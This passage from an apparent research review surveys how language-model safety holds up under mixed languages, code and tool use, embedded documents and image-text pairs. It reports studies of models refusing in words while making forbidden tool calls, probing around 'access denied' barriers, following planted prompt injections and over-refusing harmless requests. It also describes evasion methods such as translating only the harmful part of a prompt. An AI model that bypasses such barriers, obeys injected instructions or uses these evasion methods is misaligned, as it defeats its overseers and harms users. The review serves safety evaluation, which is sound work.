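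Spelling adds a further difficulty, because many Urdu speakers type in Roman Urdu, which uses Latin letters and has no standard spelling. In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) tested seven models on prompts with matching intent in English, Roman Urdu and a mixture of the two. The prompts covered threats, coercion, psychological distress and passive suicidal ideation (wishing to be dead without planning to act on it). Models recognised the danger less reliably in both the mixed and the wholly Roman Urdu prompts than in the English ones, so the failure can occur without mixing.

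The failures were worst for passive suicidal ideation. Unlike in the usual test of refusal, the person may not be asking for anything harmful, and a model fails by missing a sign of distress and replying as if nothing were wrong. Jamil and Rafi found that models with instruction tuning or reasoning ability did better, and concluded that the failures come more from gaps in safety training than from a basic limit on what models can do.

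*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) did compare all three versions, but for factual errors instead of harmful answers. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about the same facts in English, Hindi and Hinglish. All three models made up substantially more answers in Hindi and Hinglish than in English, so the weaker language alone was again enough to increase errors. Singh also trained simple classifiers to detect made-up answers from the models' activations. Classifiers trained on English or Hindi still worked well on Hinglish, and those trained on Hindi transferred more reliably. So a model's answers can get worse on mixed text while its activations still distinguish true answers from false ones.

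### Translating the request and the harmful content separately

Most studies mix languages throughout a sentence, which makes it hard to tell which words matter. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, divided each harmful prompt into two components and translated them independently. One component is the wording of the request, such as "write a script", and the other is the harmful content. The few words that join them always stay in English. A harmless sentence shows the method:

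- Original: "Write a recipe that can use up leftover rice."
- Request wording in Spanish: "Escribe una receta that can use up leftover rice."
- Content in Spanish: "Write a recipe that can aprovechar el arroz sobrante."

Each component could be in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 configurations. The most interesting comparison is between the last two versions in the list, which have the same meaning, use the same two languages and contain one translated component each.

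Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 harmful requests. Three language models marked the boundaries of the two components in each request, and at least two of the models agreed on both components for 245 requests. Google's translation system then translated each component separately, and a judge model checked whether the assembled prompts kept their original meaning. The study kept only the 190 requests that passed in all nine configurations. This filter removed every copyright request and left only three about chemical or biological harm, so the study provides little evidence about those subjects.

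In October 2026 they put the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, and then added GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4. Each model answered each prompt once, with its reasoning mode off. The unsafe-response rates for Spanish were:

| Model | All English | Request wording in Spanish | Harmful content in Spanish | Both in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
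| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 21.6% |

Translating the harmful content into Spanish increased unsafe responses far more than translating the request wording did on three of the models. GPT-5.4-mini changed little, refusing between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in every configuration. The results for Chinese were less consistent. Gemini behaved much as it did with Spanish, while DeepSeek's unsafe-response rate was 3.7% whichever component was in Chinese.

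The main measure in the study was refusal, because the judges agreed on it more closely. For each model and language, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the refusal rate with only the harmful content translated from the rate with only the request wording translated:

| Model | Difference in refusal, Spanish | Difference in refusal, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
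| DeepSeek | +5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 points | +2.6 points |

#### Corrections for multiple tests

A five-point difference on fewer than 200 requests comes from only a few cases. For Gemini in Spanish, the two versions led to different decisions on 14 of 188 requests. Gemini refused only the version with Spanish request wording in 12 of these cases and only the version with Spanish content in the other two, a difference of (12 − 2) / 188 = 5.3 percentage points. If the two directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.013.

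A probability of 0.013 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 in a single test. But Zhou and colleagues had planned six tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests, so they used the Holm correction. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by six, the second by five, and so on. A corrected value also can't be lower than the one before it. The smallest probability belonged to another test, so 0.013 became 0.013 × 5 = 0.065. None of the three five-point differences passed after correction, although the two Spanish ones did with a second judge model.

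The Mistral result in Spanish is much stronger: 28 cases went in one direction and two in the other. It remains significant even after correction for all twelve tests across the four models. Zhou and colleagues call it exploratory because they added Mistral after seeing the first results, and it needs to be repeated on new requests.

A comparison across all nine configurations provides better evidence about Gemini and DeepSeek than the five-point differences do. It averages over every pair of prompts that differ only in whether the harmful content is in English. Translating that content into Spanish lowered the refusal rate by 6.7 points on Gemini and 6.3 points on DeepSeek, and translating it into Chinese lowered Gemini's rate by 8.3 points. All three effects remained statistically significant after correction for 46 tests. Translating the request wording had no detectable effect on either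 model.

These models seem to base refusal mainly on the harmful content and to recognise it less reliably outside English. But the content is also longer than the request wording, averaging about 14 characters against six in the Chinese versions, so the amount of foreign text may explain part of the effect. In a pilot study, an extra phrase was sometimes translated along with the harmful content. On those requests, Gemini gave unsafe answers 13.2 points more often to the content-translated version than to the other version. The difference was zero on requests where both versions had one translated part. The two groups contained different requests, so this doesn't isolate the cause, but it led Zhou and colleagues to keep the number of translated parts equal.

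#### Human checks and harmless controls

All these rates depend on judge models, so Zhou and colleagues had two people label 185 of the answers. The labellers didn't know which model or configuration each answer came from. They agreed on whether the answer was a refusal in 183 cases. One judge model matched the final human labels in 182 cases, and the other in 183.

Agreement was lower on unsafe answers. The people found 15 among the 185, while the main judge counted 20, including 14 that the people had also found unsafe. The unsafe-response rates in the first table may therefore be somewhat too high. This affects comparisons between configurations less, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes in each. Switching to the second judge changed the differences in unsafe-response rates on Gemini and DeepSeek by at most 1.1 points.

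Zhou and colleagues also tested 50 harmless requests in all nine configurations, to see whether translation changes refusal in general or only refusal of harmful requests. The differences between translating the request wording and translating the content ranged from −8 to +6 points, and none was statistically significant. With 50 requests, one changed answer moves a refusal rate by two points, so this control could easily miss an effect of the size seen on Gemini. It therefore doesn't establish whether the models became worse at detecting harm or less inclined to refuse.

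### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

A model may also refuse less because it can't read the mixed prompt. Zhou and colleagues checked this by asking Gemini, in a separate query, to state what each prompt requested and what it was about. Gemini identified both correctly for 70.4% of the prompts. When the researchers kept only requests that Gemini had understood in both versions, the difference in refusal was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the original 5.3 for both. Poor comprehension therefore doesn't explain the difference. The check is imperfect because translation itself affects which prompts a model understands, and the remaining requests may be unusually easy.

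Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer than it is. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes tests by a volunteer team on Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model. The team wrote harmful prompts based on recent news, mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. Many of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Instead, the model replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced incoherent text. The team labelled these answers "confused".

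The model refused 66% of the prompts, was confused by about 30%, and gave unsafe answers to about 4%. An evaluation that sorts answers only into safe and unsafe would have rated it 96% safe. If a later version understood every prompt but otherwise behaved the same way, its unsafe-response rate would be about 4% if it refused all the prompts that had confused the earlier version, and about 34% if it complied with them all. The current figures can't show where in this range it would fall. The results are preliminary and come from an ongoing project with limited computing power.

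Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, measured comprehension of mixed text directly, with no safety element. They took standard tests of reading, general knowledge and logical inference, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace nouns with their equivalents in another language. Eight open models answered both the original and the mixed questions. Accuracy for English and Arabic on four of them was:

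| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% | 48% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 63% |

Foreign nouns made English text harder for the models to understand, but English nouns, which come from the models' best language, made Arabic text easier. Larger models lost less accuracy but still lost some. Adding four foreign languages to a question did not consistently lower accuracy more than adding two.

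Mohamed and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was an instruction telling the model that the text mixed languages. This raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy on the mixed questions to between 70% and 72%, above its score in plain English. But it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on English with Chinese nouns from 67% to 50%.

The other remedy was to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,600 examples in which it had to produce a mixed sentence from an English sentence and its translation. The sentences came from transcripts of TED talks and were unrelated to the test questions. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower on English with Arabic nouns than on English alone, and 7 points lower on English with French nouns. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4 and 3 points respectively, recovering over a third of the loss in each case.

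That recovery could make a model more or less safe. A model that reads mixed prompts better may recognise harm more often, or it may become better at carrying out harmful requests that used to confuse it. Mohamed and colleagues did not test refusal, but fine-tuning of this kind could widen the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described. A developer who improves a model's understanding of mixed text should therefore measure its refusals again.

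### Whether mixing adds risk of its own

In the results of Yoo and colleagues, mixed prompts produced more unsafe answers than Javanese ones, 30.4% against 26.0%. That looks like a small extra risk from mixing. But models also understood the mixed prompts more often. If unsafe answers come only from prompts that a model understood, the rates among understood prompts are

Javanese: 26.0 / 63.2 = 41%

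Mixed: 30.4 / 74.4 = 41%

The corresponding rate for English is 15%. By this rough measure, mixing up to ten languages was on average about as risky as using Javanese alone, though the rate for the mixture was higher than for Javanese on three of the six models and lower on the other three.

The data of Zhou and colleagues allow a cleaner check. Suppose that translating each component adds a fixed amount to the unsafe-response rate, and that combining languages adds nothing more. Then, as in the additive model of risk scores,

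rate(both English) + rate(both Spanish) = rate(only wording Spanish) + rate(only content Spanish)

On Gemini, both sides come to 13.3. On Mistral they are 32.7 and 34.2, which is less than one percentage point of extra risk for each mixed version. The gap is larger on DeepSeek, at 11.0 against 15.3, or about two points for each mixed version. Zhou and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's refusals in Spanish departed from additivity. Of eight such tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, this was the only result that remained significant after their correction.

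Combining Spanish with Chinese gave a similar result. On all four models, the average unsafe-response rate differed by no more than a percentage point between prompts with one component in each language and prompts with both components in the same language. Almost all the extra risk came from moving the harmful content out of English, and whether the rest of the prompt was in the same language made little difference.

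This evidence has two limits. The joining words were always English, so even prompts with both components in Spanish were partly English, and the study included no comparison with fully translated prompts. Spanish and Chinese are also among the languages that models handle best. The Minionese benchmark, which also translates only the harmful part of a prompt, covers a wider range of 18 languages.

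Mixing languages does seem to reduce comprehension slightly in itself. In most of the comparisons by Mohamed and colleagues, accuracy on English with foreign nouns fell between the accuracies for the two pure languages, or matched the lower one. The exceptions were the largest models in languages they knew well. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but 65% in English with French nouns. Llama 3.1 70B scored one point lower on English with French or German nouns than on the weaker of the two pure languages. These gaps are small, and awkward substitutions by Claude could account for some of them, but a weaker language cannot explain a score below that of both pure languages.

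### What government and developer tests cover

The largest official exercise in this area tested languages one at a time. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. People fluent in each language reviewed the answers. On average, 85.1% of the answers from one model and 73.7% from the other were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

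Some translated prompts accidentally mixed languages because they kept English names, which Vij and colleagues list as a limitation. The Farsi prompts combined two scripts that run in opposite directions, and the reviewers could not tell how much this had affected the answers. Mixed language was not a test condition, so the exercise did not measure its effect, and the amount of mixed input is unknown.

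In every language except English and French, the models sometimes mixed languages in their answers. One model replied to Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time, entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time and in a mix of Cantonese and Mandarin 7% of the time. Comprehension problems distorted the safety results. Some Telugu answers were so hard to read that reviewers could count them as safe even though they were not refusals, and some French answers were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the prompt.

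OpenAI states that the harmful-content tests for GPT-5 "cover multiple languages", which could be true even if every prompt was in a single language. Pooled results from such tests may therefore reveal little about bilingual prompts. A useful report would give the rate for bilingual prompts alongside the rates for the same requests in each language alone, and would count confused answers separately from refusals.

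## Tests of finished models: prose with code, and requests nested in other formats

A harmful request can also reach a model as a programming task, a job for an outside tool or a passage in an attached file. As with languages, the model has to recognise a familiar request in an unfamiliar form. But code and tools also change what the model produces, and an attached file can make it unclear who is giving the instruction.

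### The effect of form alone

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how much rewording alone changes the way models respond to harmful requests. They took 370 harmful requests from existing test sets and prepared four other versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek answered every version, and Claude judged the answers.

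No version produced the most unsafe answers on every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were statistically significant after correction, and five of those showed fewer unsafe answers. The only significant increase was on GPT-4o-mini, from 7.6% in English to 13.5% in Chinese. The Chinese–English mixture never raised a model's rate by more than 0.3 percentage points, and it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 14.9% to 6.5%.

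These averages don't show how many individual requests got a safe answer in one version and an unsafe answer in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's highest rate of unsafe answers for any one version was 14.9%, with the original wording, but 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one version. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in another version. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to fail at random, so Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times. This produced no new unsafe answers, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, at least at the low-randomness setting they used.

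Rewording also led models to refuse 6–18% of the harmless prompts they had answered in the original form. The two sets of prompts were not matched, but the similar rates suggest that rewording can change a model's decision in either direction. None of the versions was code, structured data or a quoted document, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in those formats.

### Requests for harmful code

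Ren, Gao and colleagues found in *CodeAttack* (2024) that eight models' average rate of unsafe responses rose from 51% to 78% as inputs became less like natural language.

Many other tests consist of requests to write malicious software. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of such requests, which range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. They concluded that refusal rates from different collections cannot be compared, because the collections differ in their prompts, malware categories and methods of labelling answers. None of the thirteen includes Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of how well raters agreed on what counts as a refusal.

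Some collections also mix requests for an explanation, such as how a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) works, with requests for a working program. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all the requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Both kinds of request can be plain English prose, so the gap may have more to do with the format of the answer than with that of the input. A model may learn to withhold harmful prose without learning to withhold harmful code.

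*Code as a Weapon* (2026) sorts existing prompts into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. An early release had 1,554 code requests and 388 knowledge requests.

Results vary even more when requests are disguised. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) tested models from 2024 on malware requests disguised in eleven ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 61% of requests on average, but the rate ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the disguise. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 77% and Mistral Large 30%. The most direct measure of carry-over would compare refusal rates for the same harmful task in prose alone and in prose with pasted code, but none of these figures makes that comparison.

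### Refusals in chat and actions through tools

An agent receives the user's prose along with a structured description of each tool. To use a tool, it writes a structured call containing the tool's name and values, such as a city and a date for a weather service. The input is therefore mixed, and the model must also express its decision in a new format.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use on matched requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. Each request came in three versions: a chat message, an ordinary request to a model with tools, and a request to a model with tools that added pressure to comply. A program checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval. It wrongly flagged only 1.4–3.4%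 of the harmless runs.

The table gives results for the ordinary tool version. The last column is calculated from the published rates. For example, Llama made unsafe calls on 28.9% of all harmful requests. It had refused 76% of the requests in chat, and it made unsafe calls on 22.9% of those, which accounts for 17.4 points of the total (0.76 × 22.9). The remaining 11.5 points come from the other 24% of requests, so the rate for those was 48%.

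| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal does carry over to some extent, since every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests. The rate was about half as high for Llama and Gemma, but only slightly lower for Qwen. These differences may overstate the carry-over, because the requests a model refuses in chat are probably more obviously harmful.

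Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety. The model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, and it used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Pressure in the prompt had less effect than the presence of tools. It raised the rate on refused requests to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models.

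One important confound in the study is that only the tool versions name specific tools, so Gupta and colleagues cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. A cleaner test would keep the wording fixed and only add or remove the tools.

#### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse a request in writing but make the forbidden tool call in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in 17,420 runs of six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. When the system prompt contained a safety reminder instead, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

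Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they seem. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that followed the last tool call, so a model might have opened a file, found that it was confidential and then declined to share it. Opening the file was still forbidden, but the model may have detected the problem only after opening it. Five of the seven harmful scenarios used adversarial framing, so the rates don't represent everyday use.

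The system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 73% with the safety reminder and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude avoided them in 80% of neutral runs, but mainly because it made no tool calls in 74%. When they did use a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

*Before Retrieval Begins* examines a simpler decision, whether to open a web page whose address is in the request. Seven small open models opened the page in 8–90% of cases when the request was harmful, and in 95–100% when the request was to summarise the same page, so the purpose of the request affected their decision. But in about a third of the cases where a model opened the page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

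A model could also give harmful answers without opening the page. Mistral 7B opened it for only 8% of harmful requests, but it often answered harmfully from its own knowledge when it made no tool call, so its overall rate of harmful answers was 67%. Counting only harm that followed a tool call would have given a rate of 8%.

A small training trial in the same study suggests that training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls. Each of the seven models was trained on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the data. In three of them, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still opened the page for about 95% or more of the harmless requests. The other four lost some or all of their normal tool use or produced garbled calls. Because each model had only one training run, the trial gives little idea of how often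 this transfer happens.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which attackers assembled individually harmless calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%.

### Whose instruction an inner passage is

A passage inside a document may come from someone other than the user, whereas both halves of a question written half in English and half in German come from the user. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the email contains the line "Please send this to all your colleagues". Forwarding an email is harmless, and the assistant should do it if the user asks. Here the user has asked only for a summary, so the assistant should mention the supplier's request without acting on it.

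Whether a model should follow requests inside a document depends partly on what the user asked it to do. A pupil who uploads a worksheet and writes "please fill this in" has authorised the model to answer the questions on the sheet. If the pupil had asked only for a translation, the model would not be authorised to answer them.

Attackers exploit confusion about this through prompt injection, in which they try to redirect a model by placing instructions in text it will read. In an indirect attack, the instructions are in third-party content, such as a web page or a file.

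#### Training models to rank instructions

Developers respond by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from web pages, files and tools has no authority of its own. The training presents the model with conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the higher-ranking one. It must also include legitimate requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every instruction that appears in an unusual place.

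OpenAI published results for GPT-5 Mini before and after such training on the IH-Challenge dataset. The model's score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. On one test of over-refusal, where higher is better, its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, and on another it fell from 0.91 to 0.90. In ordinary conversation, its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

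A fixed set of conflicts soon becomes too easy. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play to find new weaknesses. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-6 Astra to resist malicious instructions while still completing the user's task.

#### Published rates of resistance

In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that resistance to indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. GPT-6 Sol, which followed in October, scored 97.13%, according to the journalist Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (2026).

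These are averages per query, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). Harder attacks succeed more often. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

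In another test, an agent with a browsing task could reach only a simulated message board, which contained instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so neither rate estimates how often it occurs in normal use.

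### Missing the harm and losing track of authority

A model that follows a bad instruction in a document may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have treated the document's author as its user. A test can separate these failures by varying the instruction and the user's request independently:

| Instruction in the document | User writes "do what it asks" | User writes "summarise this" |
|---|---|---|
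| Translate the second paragraph | Translate it | Summarise, without translating |
| Write a threatening letter | Decline | Summarise, without writing the letter |

A model that writes the letter only when the user tells it to follow the document has failed to recognize the harm. One that translates the paragraph when the user wanted a summary has failed to recognize whose instructions to follow. In the bottom right-hand case, recognizing either the harm or whose instructions to follow is enough to give the right result.

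Most of the published evidence covers only part of this table. In the tool studies, the user asks for the harmful action directly, so there is no doubt about who authorised it. Gray Swan's attacks involve harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments, and a model could resist many of them by recognising the danger, without tracking who gave the instruction. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a harmless instruction that nobody authorised, like the supplier's request to forward an email.

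A model that gives embedded text less authority must still take account of the information in it. For example, it should respect an "access denied" message even though the message comes from a tool. When OpenAI tested how models react to such barriers, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. According to Bao, OpenAI has observed that its newer models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injections. If a model dismissed a genuine warning as an injection, training against injections would have made it less safe.

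### Structured data and several levels of nesting

There is least evidence on requests in structured data, such as spreadsheets and database records, and on requests nested several levels deep. Gupta and colleagues' setup can't place an instruction inside a document that a tool returns, and the published rates of resistance to prompt injection don't distinguish instructions nested one level deep from those nested three levels deep.

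Deeper nesting could lead to more errors because the assistant has to judge at each level whether the user has authorised the instructions there. Suppose a user asks an assistant to handle a support ticket containing a customer's email, which quotes a form with instructions. The assistant has to decide whether the user's request covers instructions in the ticket, the email and the form. If it judged each level correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right in 0.98³ ≈ 94% of cases. Real errors may be more common and may not be independent. To measure them, researchers would need to place the same instruction at different depths, with and without the user's authorisation, and include harmless instructions at each depth.

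## Tests of finished models: images, sound and text together

A picture sometimes contains the whole request, as when someone photographs a worksheet, but more often it supplies only part of the meaning. The question "Can I cross now?" needs a different answer if the photograph shows a red traffic light, although neither the question nor the photograph is harmful alone. Theory gives the least reason to expect safety training on single kinds of input to carry over when the harm exists only in the combination.

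Many older image tests paired a picture with a question that was already harmful, so a model could pass by reading only the text. Newer tests use parts that are harmless alone, and the most detailed of these tests also labels each part separately.

### One pair, three labels

Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, collected 8,187 pairs, each with a real photograph and a short text, covering 15 categories of harm. Each pair has separate labels for the image, the text and the two together. Trained annotators at Apple, usually three per item, labelled the texts and the pairs, and one of the researchers labelled the images.

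Each label is "safe", "borderline" or "unsafe". Borderline material touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, and a model should normally respond to it helpfully. An example is a page from a chemistry textbook paired with the question "what could we create with these mixtures?"

One of their examples combines a photograph of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". The photograph is safe because it shows only a building, and the sentence is safe because the writer might be thinking about skydiving. Together they suggest the writer may be considering suicide, so the joint label is "unsafe". The model in the example missed this and replied that it is good to try new things.

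Three labels with three possible values give 27 patterns, of which 17 occur in practice. A clearly unsafe text, for instance, never forms part of a safe pair. Four of the 17 patterns show the range:

| Image alone | Text alone | Pair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A violent photograph with a request to help repeat the violence |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | An ordinary photograph with an openly violent question |
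| Unsafe | Safe | Borderline | A disturbing historical photograph with a question about its date |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | The rooftop and the sentence about falling |

Five models sorted the pairs into the three classes. When both parts and the pair were unsafe, the models were right about 90% of the time. When two safe parts made an unsafe pair, accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 55%, so some models did worse than the 33% expected from random guessing. Adding up a risk score for each part would fail in the same way, because two low scores usually give a low total.

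The second result is based on little data. Palaskar and colleagues list 126 comparisons between annotators for this pattern, and each pair labeled by three annotators gives three comparisons, so there are probably only about 40 pairs. With 40 pairs, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The drop from 90% is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences between models.

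The models also made the opposite error, tending to flag safe and borderline pairs when one part looked unsafe, such as a neutral question about a disturbing historical photograph. A model that reacts to alarming parts will make both errors, because it misses dangerous pairs in which neither part is alarming and flags safe pairs that contain an alarming part.

#### Errors on the parts and errors on the pair

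In 34% of the cases where a model gave an image-text pair the wrong label, it had labelled both the image and the text correctly. In the rest, it had misjudged the image, the text or both. Palaskar and colleagues take the 34% as evidence that models can't combine what they understand separately. But the figure covers every kind of wrong joint label, including false alarms and confusions between borderline and unsafe, so it doesn't measure what share of missed dangers come from a failure to combine.

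Average scores don't show an unusual weakness on pairs either. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 72.2% of the images and 80.6% of the texts correctly. If those errors were independent, it would get both parts right 58% of the time (0.722 × 0.806), and it labelled 65.4% of the pairs correctly. The failure to combine image and text is therefore concentrated in particular patterns that are too rare in the dataset to affect the average much.

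#### What the seventeen models did

The results for all seventeen models come from a simpler two-class task that counts borderline pairs as safe. The measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most unsafe pairs and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest among the models, at 74.6%, while human annotators scored 91%.

This task also shows why a test needs harmless pairs. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test, contains 400 pairs, all of them unsafe. The open model GLM-4.1V scored 99.8% on MSTS, the highest of the seventeen models, but only 51.9% on VLSU, the lowest. A program that called everything unsafe would score 100% on MSTS and about 49% on VLSU, where a third of the pairs are unsafe. GLM-4.1V's near-perfect score on MSTS may therefore mostly reflect a tendency to call pairs unsafe.

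Other findings from VLSU cover far fewer models:

| Measurement | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or not | Label the pair | 17 |
| Image, text and pair compared | Label each one | 6 |
| Accuracy by pattern, and effect of structured reasoning | Label the pair | 5 |
| Refusal rate | Answer the pair | 2 |

### Labelling a pair and answering it

Most of these results come from asking a model to label a pair, not to answer a user. A model may recognise danger when asked about it but overlook it while helping with something else. A model that labels a pair correctly may also answer badly, for example by giving a curt refusal to the person on the rooftop, who needs support.

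Palaskar and colleagues had two models answer the pairs, once with an instruction that stressed being harmless and once with an instruction that stressed being helpful. GPT-4o judged the answers. The refusal rates were:

| Model and instruction | Safe pairs | Borderline pairs | Unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
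| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

The helpful instruction largely stopped Gemini from refusing borderline pairs, but Gemini then answered almost half of the unsafe ones. The same instruction made Qwen refuse more safe pairs and fewer unsafe ones. These rates pool all the patterns, so they don't show how often either model answers a pair whose parts are dangerous only in combination.

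Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, tested answers to exactly that kind of pair. Their set has 1,960 pairs and uses each request with both a safe and an unsafe picture. A question about how to practise running, for example, is harmless on a clear path but calls for a warning at the edge of a cliff. Of the pairs, 1,200 are ordinary chat questions, and the rest are household instructions to a robot. In the chat questions, the best models responded suitably at these rates:

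| Model | Safe picture | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 19.8% |

Claude had the highest average across the chat and robot tasks combined, at 64.0%. A model that always helped, whatever the picture, would score 50%.

On MSTS, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers and GPT-4o gave 1%. The two tests differ in what the user asks. In MSTS, the user always asks "Should I …?" or says "I am going to …", and the rest of the sentence refers to something in the picture, such as a bottle of bleach. This in effect invites the model's opinion of the plan. In the other test, the user asks for help with an activity, and the model has to give a warning that the user didn't request. MSTS also counts an answer as unsafe only if it encourages or assists the dangerous act.

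An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. When they asked the models to classify a request as safe or unsafe instead of answering it, every model's average accuracy improved, and GPT-4o's improved the most. GPT-4o could evidently recognise many of the dangers it had failed to address when answering. The models also became more likely to label safe situations unsafe. Results from labelling tasks such as VLSU may therefore overstate both how often a model would warn a user and how often it would needlessly refuse.

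### The same request without the picture

To isolate the effect of the picture, Röttger and colleagues rewrote each of their 400 pairs as text, replacing words like "this" with the name of the object in the photograph. They tested two models on both versions, and people labelled every answer. Their category "safe by accident" covers harmless answers in which the model missed the danger, for example because it misread the picture.

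| Model | Unsafe, with picture | Unsafe, text only | Safe by accident, with picture | Safe by accident, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 7.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

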